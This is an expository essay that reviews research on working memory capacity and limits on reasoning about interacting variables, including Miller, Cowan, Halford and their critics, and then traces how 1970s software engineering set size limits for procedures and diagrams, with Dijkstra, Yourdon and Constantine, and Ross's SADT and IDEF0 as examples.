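# Working memory limits and the design of programs and AI systems that people can check

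## What working memory holds and how its capacity is measured

Working memory is the mental system that holds a small amount of information for a short time while a person uses it. People use it to remember a phone number between reading it and dialing it, or to remember the carried digit of a sum until they add the next column. Psychologists estimated its capacity at about seven items in the 1950s and at about four from around 2000. They still disagree about what counts as an item and why there is a limit at all. Programmers, and later AI researchers, adopted these numbers as a guide to how large a procedure, a set of rules or a model can be before a person can no longer check it. Whether the numbers suit that purpose depends on how psychologists arrived at them.

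Earlier authors often write "short-term memory" where later ones write "working memory". Short-term memory is only the brief holding of information, as when someone repeats a list. Working memory also includes using that information, such as rearranging it, comparing it or drawing a conclusion from it. Long-term memory is the large store of knowledge and past events that can last a lifetime. Working memory and long-term memory depend on each other. For example, a person can hold "dog" as one word only because long-term memory already contains it.

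### Span tests, rehearsal and chunks

Researchers usually measure working memory capacity with a span test. An experimenter reads out a list of unrelated digits, letters or words, often at one per second, and the subject repeats them in order. The lists get longer until the subject fails, and the span is the length of the longest list the subject can repeat. Most adults have a digit span of about seven.

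Span is hard to interpret because subjects use strategies to help them remember. Most rehearse, silently repeating the list. Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975), in *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory*, showed how much rehearsal contributes. They read eight students lists of five country names. With short names (Chad, Chile, Greece), the students put an average of 4.17 names in the right position. With long names (Somaliland, Afghanistan, Czechoslovakia), the average fell to 2.80. A memory with a fixed number of places should have held both kinds of list equally well, because each had five names.

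Memory span varies with how long words take to say, so it is not a fixed number of syllables. In a later experiment, all the words had two syllables and the two sets matched in their number of speech sounds, but people recalled 72.2% of quickly spoken words such as "wicket" and "bishop" and only 61.6% of drawn-out ones such as "harpoon" and "cyclone". Span was roughly the number of words a person can read in two seconds. When subjects had to keep repeating an irrelevant sound, which prevents rehearsal, printed short words lost their advantage. People can also choose not to rehearse. A first attempt with printed words found no reliable effect of word length, and when Baddeley and colleagues asked further subjects what method they had used, those who did better on the long words reported picturing them instead of repeating them. A span of seven therefore depends partly on how fast a person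 speaks and which method they use.

Chunking complicates the count further. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit, so the number of chunks in the same material varies from person to person. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) includes the common example "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve unrelated letters exceed almost anyone's span, but a reader who knows American institutions can split these into FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, hold four chunks, and use long-term memory to recall the three letters in each. A reader who has never heard of the IRS has to hold six chunks, made up of three abbreviations and three separate letters.

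Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong associations to one another and much weaker ones to the other chunks in use. He points out that his own example falls slightly short of this definition, because the FBI and the IRS are both government agencies and CBS and IBM are both large companies, and a reader could use those links to get from one to the other. Baddeley and colleagues objected that, without an independent way to establish what a chunk is, the hypothesis that people hold a constant number of them is "essentially irrefutable". Anyone who tries to count the chunks in a computer program faces the same problem.

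### Miller's two sevens

The Harvard psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous. His paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) brought together two kinds of experiment that have little in common except that both give results near seven.

One kind is absolute judgment, in which a person hears or sees a single stimulus and says which member of a known set it is. Irwin Pollack assigned numbers to tones of different pitch, played them to listeners, and asked for each tone's number. Listeners never confused two or three tones, seldom confused four, and made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller expressed the limit in bits, the unit of information theory. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, so *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ of them. However many tones Pollack added, the listeners' answers conveyed no more than about 2.5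 bits, which means people could sort pitches into about six classes without error (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7).

People could distinguish about five levels of loudness, about four strengths of salt water, and ten or more positions of a pointer between two marks. Across all the dimensions for which Miller had data, the mean was about 6.5 classes, with a range of 3 to 15. This limit applies only to stimuli that differ in one respect. When Pollack and a colleague varied six properties of a sound together, listeners could identify about 150 kinds of sound.

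The other kind of experiment is the span test, which measures what Miller called immediate memory. He first thought that a single limit might explain both results. If people can take in only a fixed amount of information, their span should shrink as each item carries more of it. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. An isolated English word carries about 10 bits, so people should remember only two or three words. J. R. M. Hayes tested this with five kinds of material and found a span of about nine for binary digits and about five for words, a much smaller drop than a fixed information limit would produce. Pollack repeated the experiment more elaborately with essentially the same result. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgment, while the number of chunks limits immediate memory, and that it is a "fundamental mistake" to treat the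 two as aspects of one process.

Miller closed his article by listing other sevens, such as the wonders of the world and the deadly sins, and withheld judgment on whether anything deep lay behind them. He suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan reads the magical number as a rhetorical device in an article that was really about chunking. Miller took care to deny that seven is a general limit on what a mind can handle, though some writers cite him for that claim.

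### Cowan's four

Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, observed that an ordinary span score partly reflects aids such as rehearsal and grouping. Someone who repeats eight digits may be rehearsing five of them while attending to the other three. Cowan calls such a score a compound estimate. He defines capacity more strictly, as the number of chunks a person can recall without these aids. Experimenters can limit them by presenting too many items too briefly to rehearse or group, or by having subjects repeat a single word aloud throughout the task. Cowan also looked for points where performance suddenly worsens as items are added, and for indirect signs of a limit, such as people's tendency to recall long lists in bursts of about four items.

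Cowan and colleagues used this method in an experiment published in 1999. Adults played a computer game in which they matched pictures whose names rhymed, while headphones played lists of digits for them to ignore. Sixteen times in a session, the game vanished just after a list ended, and the players had to enter the digits they had just heard, which they had had little chance to rehearse or group. The 35 adults placed an average of 3.51 digits correctly, compared with 5.43 when they listened to the lists on purpose. The effect of list length matters more than these averages. Scores rose with list length when people paid attention to the digits, but stayed flat when they ignored them, as they should if a fixed number of places limited recall.

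Individuals varied around that average, from about 2 digits to almost 6, and first-grade children averaged 2.34. A design rule that assumes people can hold four items therefore overestimates the capacity of many competent adults.

Experiments with pictures gave similar numbers. In 1960, George Sperling flashed arrays of letters for a twentieth of a second, and viewers could report about four letters, whatever the size of the array. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people an array of up to twelve small coloured squares for a tenth of a second and, after a blank interval, showed it again, sometimes with one colour changed. People noticed almost every change when there were one to three squares, did slightly worse with four, and much worse with more than four.

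The most direct evidence for measuring working memory in chunks comes from teaching people new ones. Zhijian Chen and Cowan drilled subjects on arbitrary pairs of words until each pair had become a unit. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, recount that when rehearsal was blocked, people recalled about three units, whether each unit was one word or two. When rehearsal was allowed and recall was scored strictly for order, the number of words mattered, and people did about as well with eight single words as with four pairs. Counting chunks and counting words can therefore both be right, under different conditions. Cowan's estimate for young adults has stayed at three to five chunks.

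Those conditions leave out much of what people do when they think. Cowan excludes tasks in which the display stays in view during recall, because people can then look again and refill working memory. He also excludes tasks in which people must store intermediate results along with the items, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one three places back, which is hard even though only three items are involved. Reading a program has both features, so the figure of four is not an estimate for someone doing it. The code stays on the screen, which should help the reader, but having to keep working things out should make the task harder.

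In the digit experiment, the fixed ceiling disappeared when Cowan and colleagues gave credit for any correct digit, regardless of its position in the list. Adults then scored above 90% on lists of four to six digits. Guessing explains some of this, since the chance of naming a correct digit by luck rises with the length of the list. But people may also have remembered the digits and lost track of their order.

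### Slots, a shared resource, or confusion

Cowan places the limit in attention, which he argues can hold at most about four chunks. The simplest model of this kind gives working memory a fixed number of slots, each holding one object. Once the slots are full, a person stores nothing about the next object and can only guess when asked about it. The rival view treats capacity as a resource that people can divide among any number of objects, but they remember each object less precisely as its share shrinks. A person checking five items would lose one entirely under a four-slot model, whereas under the resource view they would remember all five less precisely and might not notice the loss.

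Luck and Vogel provided one of the main arguments for slots. They showed people bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and the presence of a gap, and people remembered all four properties of each bar as easily as any one of them. If people had been dividing a limited resource among details, the extra properties should have made the task harder. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a later test in which a mathematical model with fixed slots, random guessing and a single value for capacity closely predicted people's answers across different versions of the task.

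Supporters of the resource view cite measurements of precision. Paul Bays and Masud Husain found in 2008 that people's memory for the position and orientation of objects became less exact with each object added, well before the supposed four slots were full. People also remember simple shapes better than intricate ones, according to *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, which reviews this work. A model in which each slot holds one whole object, however detailed, does not predict that difference.

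Two further results count against the idea that working memory is a budget people can divide as they please. *Visual Working Memory Cannot Trade Quantity for Quality* tested whether people can choose to remember more colours less exactly. They appeared able to when they had 1.2 seconds to study the display. The trade-off disappeared when they also had to repeat two digits aloud, which kept them from naming the colours to themselves, so they had evidently been relying on the names. People had also seemed to hold more pictures of real things than plain colours. *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* traces this advantage to the use of new pictures on every trial, which lets long-term memory recognise a picture as familiar. When the same pictures recurred across trials, capacity was similar for meaningful and simple objects.

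A different explanation addresses the unresolved question about order. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths, then asked for one word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. They had kept the words but lost the bindings, the temporary links between each word and its place. If Oberauer is right, counting remembered items doesn't measure what limits working memory. Someone who remembers that a program is working with the values 3, 7 and 12 can do little with them after forgetting which variable has which value.

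The limit may not come from a shortage of storage. Aneri Soni and Michael Frank of Brown University built a computer model of the brain circuits that manage working memory and trained it to recall which way each of several coloured blocks had pointed. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Working Memory Limits Tied to Learning, Not Just Capacity* reports that the model came to store similar colours, such as blue and light blue, together. A version with plenty of storage but no ability to chunk did worse because it never learned to use that storage. The model also has features of both sides of the older dispute. It has something like slots, but it learns to put several items into the same one and loses precision when it does, so its errors look like those of a shared resource.

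In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in current language models. They removed the storage limit by giving it full access to everything it had already received, and varied only the number of symbols it had to track at once. Learning still became harder as that number rose.

*No Coincidence, George*, by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, proposes a reason for such limits in reply to Miller's closing remark. To generalise from past experience, a mind needs to represent similar things, such as red and orange, in similar ways. That similarity also makes them easy to confuse when a task requires telling them apart, and the confusion grows with every item added. On this account, the limits on judging tones and on remembering lists have a common cause.

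All three arguments rest on models and mathematics. They show that a limit of a few items could arise in a system with room to spare, but not that the human limit arose this way. There is little evidence that people can train the limit itself. Luck told Cowan about a graduate student who spent months on tasks of this kind and reached a capacity of about six.

### Larger chunks and help from outside

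Training has a much larger effect on the size of chunks. Miller reports an experiment by Sidney Smith on strings of ones and zeros, of which people can normally repeat about nine. Smith renamed the digits in groups. With groups of three, 101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0 and 100 becomes 4, so eighteen binary digits become six ordinary ones. Subjects who studied a scheme for five or ten minutes improved, but by less than the reduction in digits would predict, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about forty binary digits without error.

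William Chase and Herbert Simon found the same thing in chess players in 1973. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. He remembered real positions better because he knew thousands of familiar groupings, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and could take in each as one thing. Chase and Simon identified the groups partly by timing, since players put down the pieces of one group in quick succession and paused before starting the next. Cowan reports that Fernand Gobet and Simon concluded from later work that experts differ from other players in the size of their chunks and not in the number.

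Such skill does not transfer to other kinds of material. Live Science describes a man who could repeat lists of up to 80 digits but only about seven words, like everyone else. This complicates program design, because the author of a piece of code may see four familiar patterns where a newcomer sees forty separate lines. Any limit stated in lines or rules will therefore be too strict for the author or too loose for the newcomer.

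In Cowan's account, a person forms a new chunk by attending to all its items together, so a new chunk can combine only about four items. An existing chunk counts as one item however large it is, so people can keep combining chunks with no obvious end. They can also move between levels. Someone asked to name fruits may list apple, banana, orange and pear, return to the general idea of fruit, and then list berries. The limit applies within each level, which is why a person can give an orderly account of far more than four things.

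External memory is anything outside the head, such as paper or a screen, that holds information so that a person doesn't have to. Daniel Reisberg and colleagues trained people to store digits on their fingers during a span test, and their scores went up. Someone with a list on paper doesn't have to hold its items in memory, but still has to find the right item again and combine it in working memory with the other relevant ones.

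### Recalling, combining and finding errors

"Checking" a program or a model can mean recalling items, combining them in one inference, or finding an error while looking at the text. Memory limits affect each of these tasks differently.

Readers need recall when they carry details from one part of a program to another, such as from a procedure's definition to a distant line that uses it. Span experiments measure a similar ability. A reader can probably hold three to five chunks when too busy to rehearse, and somewhat more when there is time to repeat the details silently. Quizzing readers on a program they can no longer see also tests recall, but a good score does not show that they could have judged whether the program was correct.

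The ability to combine items in one inference is at least partly separate from the ability to hold them in mind. In the 1970s, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch had people remember a few letters or digits while they worked on a reasoning or comprehension task. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* recounts that holding three items impaired neither memory nor reasoning. If a single store with about four places had served both tasks, three items should have nearly filled it, leaving little room for reasoning. A person's memory span is therefore a poor guide to how many conditions that person can weigh together. Psychologists who study reasoning have had to measure that number with separate tasks, which point to a limit of about four interacting variables.

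Finding an error with the text in view demands the least recall, because the page serves as external memory that the reader can consult as often as necessary. The hard part is knowing what to compare with what, and bringing together two passages that are each harmless alone. The task also depends on whether the reader is looking for a fault or vouching that there is none. Rensink's *Four-sight in Hindsight*, a reply to Cowan, notes that experiments on changing displays give two estimates of visual capacity: four items when people detect that something has changed, and one when they detect that nothing has. Such displays are very different from program text, so the numbers should not be applied to it. The asymmetry may still matter for program review, because a reviewer who approves a program is vouching that nothing is wrong with it.

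## How many interacting variables people can reason about at once

Graeme Halford of the University of Queensland, with Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain, asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables jointly affected an outcome. The task required people to combine a lot of information but remember very little, so it could test how many variables they can reason about together. The researchers concluded in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) that a person can handle at most about four variables at once.

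### Differences between differences

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose a bakery asks customers to score its cakes out of ten. Fresh chocolate cake scores 8 and frozen chocolate cake scores 6, so freshness adds 2 points. Fresh carrot cake scores 9 and frozen carrot cake scores 3, so freshness adds 6 points. The size of the interaction is the difference between those two effects, 6 − 2 = 4 points.

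Now suppose that all four of those cakes had icing, and that the bakery also sells plain ones. Among the plain cakes, freshness adds 2 points to chocolate and 3 to carrot, a difference of 1. The three-way interaction between freshness, flavour and icing is the difference for iced cakes minus the difference for plain ones, 4 − 1 = 3, and finding it takes eight scores. Each further two-valued variable doubles the number of scores, so *n* variables give 2ⁿ scores, and working out their interaction takes 2ⁿ − 1 subtractions. Two variables take 4 scores and 3 subtractions, while five take 32 scores and 31 subtractions.

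The University of Queensland's press release *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes a study in which 30 academics had to complete unfinished written descriptions of interactions so that they matched sets of bars. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and the academics did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also dropped as the problems became more complex, and at the four-way level they made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

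Halford's team chose interactions because people can do most reasoning tasks one part at a time, so a correct answer doesn't show how much they combined in any single step. With an interaction, leaving out a variable can mislead them. For example, someone who averaged over iced and plain carrot cakes would find that freshness adds 4.5 points, which is true of neither kind. The team reasoned that people must therefore consider all the variables together, so a four-way interaction requires combining four.

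### Relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment comes from an earlier paper, *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. In it, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed that reasoning is limited by the number of variables a person must consider together in one step, which they called relational complexity. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money the diner has, there are two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how freely the diner spends, there are three. If hunger also matters, but only when the diner is not really poor, there are four.

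A task is as complex as its hardest step, when a person uses the least demanding method available. The number of steps doesn't affect its complexity. For example, counting the peas in a box takes a long time but never requires keeping much in mind at once.

Halford and colleagues put the limit at one relation among four variables, and called it a soft limit because estimates vary. They based it partly on memory research that put capacity at about four chunks, arguing that a variable resembles a chunk because each is an independent unit that can carry any amount of information. They had little direct evidence. They had asked 30 academic staff and graduate students, all used to statistics, to name the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The 2005 experiment was a better test because it measured people's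 performance instead of asking them to judge their own ability.

The two papers count variables differently, though. The 1998 paper includes the outcome, so a restaurant choice influenced by three things has four variables. By that count, a three-way interaction reaches the limit and a four-way interaction exceeds it. In 2005 Halford described a four-way interaction as a four-dimensional task, which excludes the outcome. The results fit either count, since performance had fallen at four-way interactions but failed completely only at five-way ones. Three is therefore a safer rule than four for how many inputs a person can follow.

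Some relations look more complex than they are. Halford and colleagues test for this by splitting a relation into simpler ones and checking whether recombining them gives the original facts and no others. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. These three facts can be recovered from a list of who plays which game and a list of where each game is played, so nobody needs to think about person, game and place together. If Mark also starts playing soccer at the school, combining the two lists wrongly implies that John plays soccer there too, so a person now has to consider all three variables together.

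The number of conditions in a program can be a poor measure of its relational complexity, because joining more conditions with "and" does not necessarily raise it. A reader can check a rule that requires ten conditions to hold by taking them one at a time. A much shorter rule may be harder to check if one setting changes what two others do.

### Ways round the limit and what they cost

People understand many ideas that involve more than four variables. According to Halford and colleagues, they do it by chunking and by working in steps.

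Chunking here means treating a relation as a single variable. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a driver can read it as one number on a dial and combine that number with others. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by time, and force is mass times acceleration, so a student can build up to force without ever combining more than four things at once. However, the relations inside a chunk are unavailable while it is treated as one variable. The dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the car covered the same distance in half the time, so the driver has to go back to all three variables to work that out. A programmer who treats a procedure as one unit also has fewer variables to consider, but has to look inside it again to see how a variable there affects one outside.

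Halford and colleagues use the term segmentation for splitting a task into parts small enough to do one after another. The hard part is finding the steps. One of their examples is a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? If the days are numbered from Sunday as 1 and *x* is tomorrow, the puzzle becomes the equation *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which most people can solve easily. The five, two and one combine to make 2, so *x* is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. People learn the steps for solving the equation in school algebra, but to solve the puzzle in words they have to devise the steps themselves, which requires first grasping how all the parts fit together.

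The same is true of the graphs. In principle, someone with a pencil could find a five-way interaction with 31 easy subtractions, considering only two numbers at a time. Anyone who already has the procedure can therefore divide the task into small steps, so the 2005 result is better read as a limit on people who have to work out the structure for themselves. People can reach the right answer by following someone else's procedure without understanding why it is valid, so anyone who checks a program this way is relying on whoever chose the steps.

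Physical objects can also let people solve a problem in steps. Glenda Andrews and Halford gave young children rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue". The children found it easier to build a tower of blocks that fit the rules than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. A child building the tower can use one rule at a time because the tower shows the result so far, while a child predicting the order has to combine two rules mentally. When the experimenters controlled for the number of relations in each decision, building was no longer significantly easier.

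When neither method is available, people may simplify the problem. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three variables and analysing them only two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be right, but the three-way interaction will go unnoticed. In the press release, Halford warned that workers who coordinate firefighting could make wrong decisions this way, especially under time pressure. For a reviewer, this is worse than giving up, because the simplified problem still produces an answer. The academics' falling confidence suggests that people get some warning, at least when they know they should consider every variable.

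### Disputes over what to count

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 1998 article with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. In one commentary, John Anderson and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University agreed that people struggle with complex relations but explained it differently. In ACT-R, their computer model of human thinking, a person has a fixed amount of activation, which makes relevant facts easier to retrieve from memory. The model divides this activation equally among the parts of the current goal, so each part gets a half if there are two, a quarter if there are four and a fifth if there are five. People therefore become slower and less accurate as the goal grows. Differences in total activation can account for differences between people.

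Anderson's group noted that a limit of four was broadly compatible with the goals in their published models. But the share per part falls only from 25% to 20% between four parts and five, so the drop in performance to chance on five-way interactions seems to need a further explanation.

In their reply, Halford and colleagues objected to an earlier ACT-R study that had measured complexity by the number of symbols in an equation. They compared problems in which both numbers vary, such as *x* + 4 = 7 and *x* + 3 = 8, with problems in which the number added is always 1, such as *x* + 1 = 7 and *x* + 1 = 8. Every equation has five symbols, but three things vary in the first set and only two in the second. Halford and colleagues thought it "intuitively likely" that the second set would be easier, but gave no data. The example is still a good argument against judging difficulty by the length of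 a text, since a symbol that never changes adds length without adding a variable.

Juan Pascual-Leone of York University in Toronto questioned how Halford and colleagues count variables. They treat a proportion such as 4/12 = 32/96 as a relation among four numbers. Pascual-Leone argued that people must also represent the ratio within each pair and the equality between the pairs, which he counted as two more units, making six. He also called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes". If people succeed at a task that should be too complex according to the theory, its supporters can always say that those people chunked it.

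Halford and colleagues answered that the theory restricts these explanations, because people cannot deal separately with variables that interact. Someone might check a proportion by working out each ratio and then comparing the two results, but each of those steps involves no more than three variables. They added that Pascual-Leone had implied that people can process seven dimensions at once from the age of 15, but had offered no evidence for this.

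Researchers still disagree about whether working memory holds four units or seven. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments comparing Cowan's four-unit model with Pascual-Leone's seven-unit one. In one of the tasks, average capacity was the same for long and short displays, which counts against one possible explanation for the gap, that some tests show their material for much less time than others.

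John Sweller, the psychologist who developed cognitive load theory, found the number of interacting variables useful for comparing tasks, but worried that the effects of complexity are hard to tell apart from those of expertise. Halford and colleagues replied that in some of their studies of children, they had first trained every child on all the components of a task, and complexity still had a large effect. They also conceded that complexity depends on the method a person uses, which depends on expertise. *Planning Following Stroke*, a later application of the theory to patients, likewise requires sound knowledge of how people perform a task before estimating its complexity. An analyst therefore cannot determine the number of interacting variables from the text of a program alone.

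### More variables or just more bars

People might fail on graphs with more variables because those graphs also have more bars to look at. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, separated the effect of the number of variables from that of the number of bars in a partial replication of the 2005 experiment. They gave 86 college students graphs about preferences for cakes that could be fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. They kept the number of bars constant by comparing a pair of simpler interactions with a single more complex one. The graphs and text stayed on the screen until the student answered. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% correct.

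| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Adding a variable while keeping the number of bars the same made students slower and less accurate. Doubling the number of bars from 8 to 16 without adding a variable also made them slower, but their accuracy stayed at 84%. The second comparison is weaker because the 16-bar problems always came later, when students had had more practice. Each student also answered only two problems of each kind.

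These results support Halford's claim that the number of variables matters in itself. They don't show a sharp limit at four variables, since students still answered nearly three quarters of the four-way problems correctly. The wording may have helped, because it treated the preference for fresh over frozen cake as a single thing and then described how that preference changed, so students had less chunking to do themselves. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their experiment cannot show whether the earlier drop to chance performance came from the fifth variable or from having 32 bars.

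The study's purpose was to test a warm-up exercise. Half the students first completed analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace burning coal and a stomach digesting food, while the others only judged analogies that were already complete. The students who completed the analogies themselves then solved four-way problems about ten seconds faster, but were not significantly more accurate.

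Graphs can also be hard to read for reasons other than the number of variables. *Learning to Detect Patterns in 2x2 Graphs* describes an experiment in which 416 adults learned by trial and error to spot one kind of pattern in graphs with two variables. They beat chance more often when looking for an interaction than when looking for the overall effect of the variable on the horizontal axis. An interaction involves both variables, so it would have been harder to spot if difficulty depended only on the number of variables.

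How much accuracy falls as relational complexity rises also depends on the task. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together*, published in January 2026, found a drop of 10–20%. An earlier study found a drop of 30–40% using Latin squares, grids in which each symbol may appear only once in every row and column.

### Possibilities in deduction

According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people make deductions by imagining the situations that would make the premises true, and a problem gets harder as the number of situations grows. If a cup is to the left of a plate and the plate is to the left of a fork, only one order is possible. If the cup is to the left of both the plate and the fork, two orders are possible, and a careful reasoner has to check a conclusion against both. Each independent yes-or-no question doubles the number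 of possibilities, so three questions leave eight, and the number grows as fast as the number of bars in Halford's graphs.

*What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* gives data on related problems, in which people drew conclusions from statements such as "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". People were least accurate when there were three statements and each compared people on two traits. The combination reduced accuracy more than the separate effects of the extra statement and the extra trait would predict, but it did not add significantly to the time people took. The experiment did not vary the number of possible situations, so it supports Johnson-Laird's theory only indirectly. The results fit Halford's view that combining information is difficult in itself.

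A problem can have more terms without being much harder. In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 students used statements such as "G > K" to put letters in order mentally before typing the answer. They averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Du and Sun classed the four-letter problems as relations among four variables. But Halford and colleagues argued in 1998 that people can assemble even an eight-item series by considering three items at a time. On that analysis, the fourth letter adds a step without making any step more complex.

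## Size limits for procedures and diagrams in software engineering

Software engineers in the 1970s also recommended breaking a long task into steps small enough to take one at a time, because many programs had become too large for anyone to understand. Some suggested a specific size for each piece, based on Miller's article on the number seven, experience with testing, or the number of lines that fit on a printed page.

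### Dijkstra's argument from a small head

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that people should write only programs they can manage intellectually. He said a competent programmer is "fully aware of the strictly limited size of his own skull".

Dijkstra had worked out the argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). If each component of a program has a probability *p* of being correct, a program with *N* components is correct with a probability of roughly *p*ᴺ. With *p* at 0.99, a program of 100 components has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 components has almost none. Testing cannot establish that a component is correct when there are too many inputs to try. A circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and Dijkstra calculated that trying them all would take more than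 10,000 years. Somebody therefore has to reason from the text of the program, and he asked what kind of text makes that possible.

Dijkstra listed three ways to reason about a program. Enumeration means following the statements one after another and considering each case of every condition. Mathematical induction handles loops by showing that a property that holds before a pass still holds after it. Abstraction means using a named operation for what it does, without looking at how it works. He thought people are too slow-witted to get far by enumeration, so they need abstraction to reduce how much they have to enumerate.

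One of his examples finds the remainder of a division. It repeatedly halves a number *dd* while keeping another number *r* smaller than *dd*. Each repetition has two statements. If *r* is 5 and *dd* is 8, the first statement halves *dd* to 4, which makes *r* too large. The second subtracts *dd* from *r* if *r* is at least as large, which leaves 1. A reader can first treat the second statement as a single action, "bring *r* back below *dd*", and check that the two statements together do the right thing. This check doesn't depend on whether the computer subtracts, so the reader can leave the two cases inside the second statement until afterwards.

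For this to work, a reader must be able to think of each part of a program in terms of its net effect alone. Dijkstra therefore proposed building programs from sequences, choices and loops, each with one entry and one exit, without statements that jump to arbitrary places. He wanted the effort of understanding a program to grow only in proportion to its length. In the 1972 lecture, he noted that some people believed this effort had to grow with the square of the length, but nobody had proved it.

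Treating an action as its net effect is much like the chunking that Halford and colleagues describe, and Dijkstra's rules specify when it is safe to lose sight of how the action works. He said only that the number of actions at each level had to be "sufficiently small", without giving a figure, and he apologised to professional psychologists for what he called his amateurish account of thinking.

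### Seven subordinates

*Structured Design* (Yourdon and Constantine, 1978) advises designers to look again at any module that calls more than ten others, or only one or two. A module is a named unit that other parts of a program can call. The book's method divides a large program into modules and draws them as a chart, with each module above the ones it calls. A module's span of control is the number of modules directly below it. Yourdon and Constantine took the term from management, and wrote that a manager's job usually becomes too complex with more than 7 ± 2 immediate subordinates.

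Yourdon and Constantine treat these limits as reasons to re-examine a design, and let the structure of the problem override them. They expected good designs to contain many modules that call only one or two others. When a module calls too many others directly, the usual remedy is to add a level in between. In their example, a payroll module directly calls the procedures for pay, deductions and taxes for hourly, salaried and outside workers. They insert a module for each kind of worker between the payroll module and these procedures. They decided against a general module for gross pay because it would only have grouped calculations that look alike. A new level therefore reduces what the reader has to think about only if it represents something in the problem.

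Yourdon and Constantine cited Miller for the number. They wrote that people can keep track of only about seven "objects, entities, or concepts at a time", and that errors rise sharply beyond that, regardless of what the items are. But Miller had not measured errors in solving problems. The book includes a curve of errors climbing steeply near seven, but no measurements of programmers to support it.

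Yourdon and Constantine's case for dividing programs assumes only that cost grows faster than size, so it does not depend on the number seven. Suppose that the cost of a program is the square of its size. A program of size 10 then costs 100, while two independent halves of size 5 cost 25 each, or 50 together. Yourdon and Constantine add a term for interaction, because someone working on one half may have to deal with some of the other half. If that share is 40%, each half has an effective size of 7 and the total is 98, so dividing the program saves almost nothing. At 50%, the total is 112.5, more than the undivided program costs. There are two modules in every case, so counting modules is not enough to tell whether a division reduces cost.

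In the late 1960s, Constantine had also collected cost figures for more than 100 real systems from several organisations. He drew charts of the cheapest and the most expensive, leaving out the module names, and tried to sort them by shape without knowing which was which. After many attempts, he found an arrangement that most of the cheap systems had and none of the expensive ones did. He never published the study, and the data disappeared when his company collapsed. Because he kept changing his criteria until they matched the costs, the result needed checking on a fresh set of systems. It also concerned the overall shape of a program, so it did not support a limit of seven in particular.

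Limits on the length of a module had even less to do with memory. Yourdon and Constantine recommended 10 to 100 statements, and mentioned a popular rule of about 50, the number of lines that fitted on a page of printer paper. They had visited organisations that enforced limits ranging from five to 500.

### Six boxes

Douglas Ross of SofTech applied a similar limit to diagrams. *Structured Analysis (SA)* (Ross, 1977) describes a language of boxes and arrows for explaining how any system works, which SofTech sold as part of the SADT method. Ross's maxim was that everything worth saying about a subject "must be expressed in six or fewer pieces". Each piece is a box, and each box can have its own diagram of up to six boxes. The third level of diagrams can therefore hold up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 boxes.

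Ross wrote in a footnote that many people had urged him to relate his limit of six to studies of the mind. He refused, because six was "simply the right number", like the little bear's portions in the Goldilocks story. Yet in the same footnote he told anyone who doubted him to read Miller's psychology paper, the only outside support he offered for the rule.

To describe how factories operate, the US Air Force adopted most of Ross's technique under the name IDEF0. The US standards agency, NIST, then made it a federal standard in *Integration Definition for Function Modeling (IDEF0)* (1993). Every diagram must have three to six boxes, except those that only show a system's surroundings. The upper limit is meant for "ease of reader comprehension" and to force authors to arrange a complex subject in levels. The lower limit ensures that each new diagram adds enough detail to be worth drawing.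 In support of the technique, NIST cited years of use by government and industry but no memory research. Microsoft's *Create IDEF0 diagrams*, a help page for its drawing software, gives the same range.

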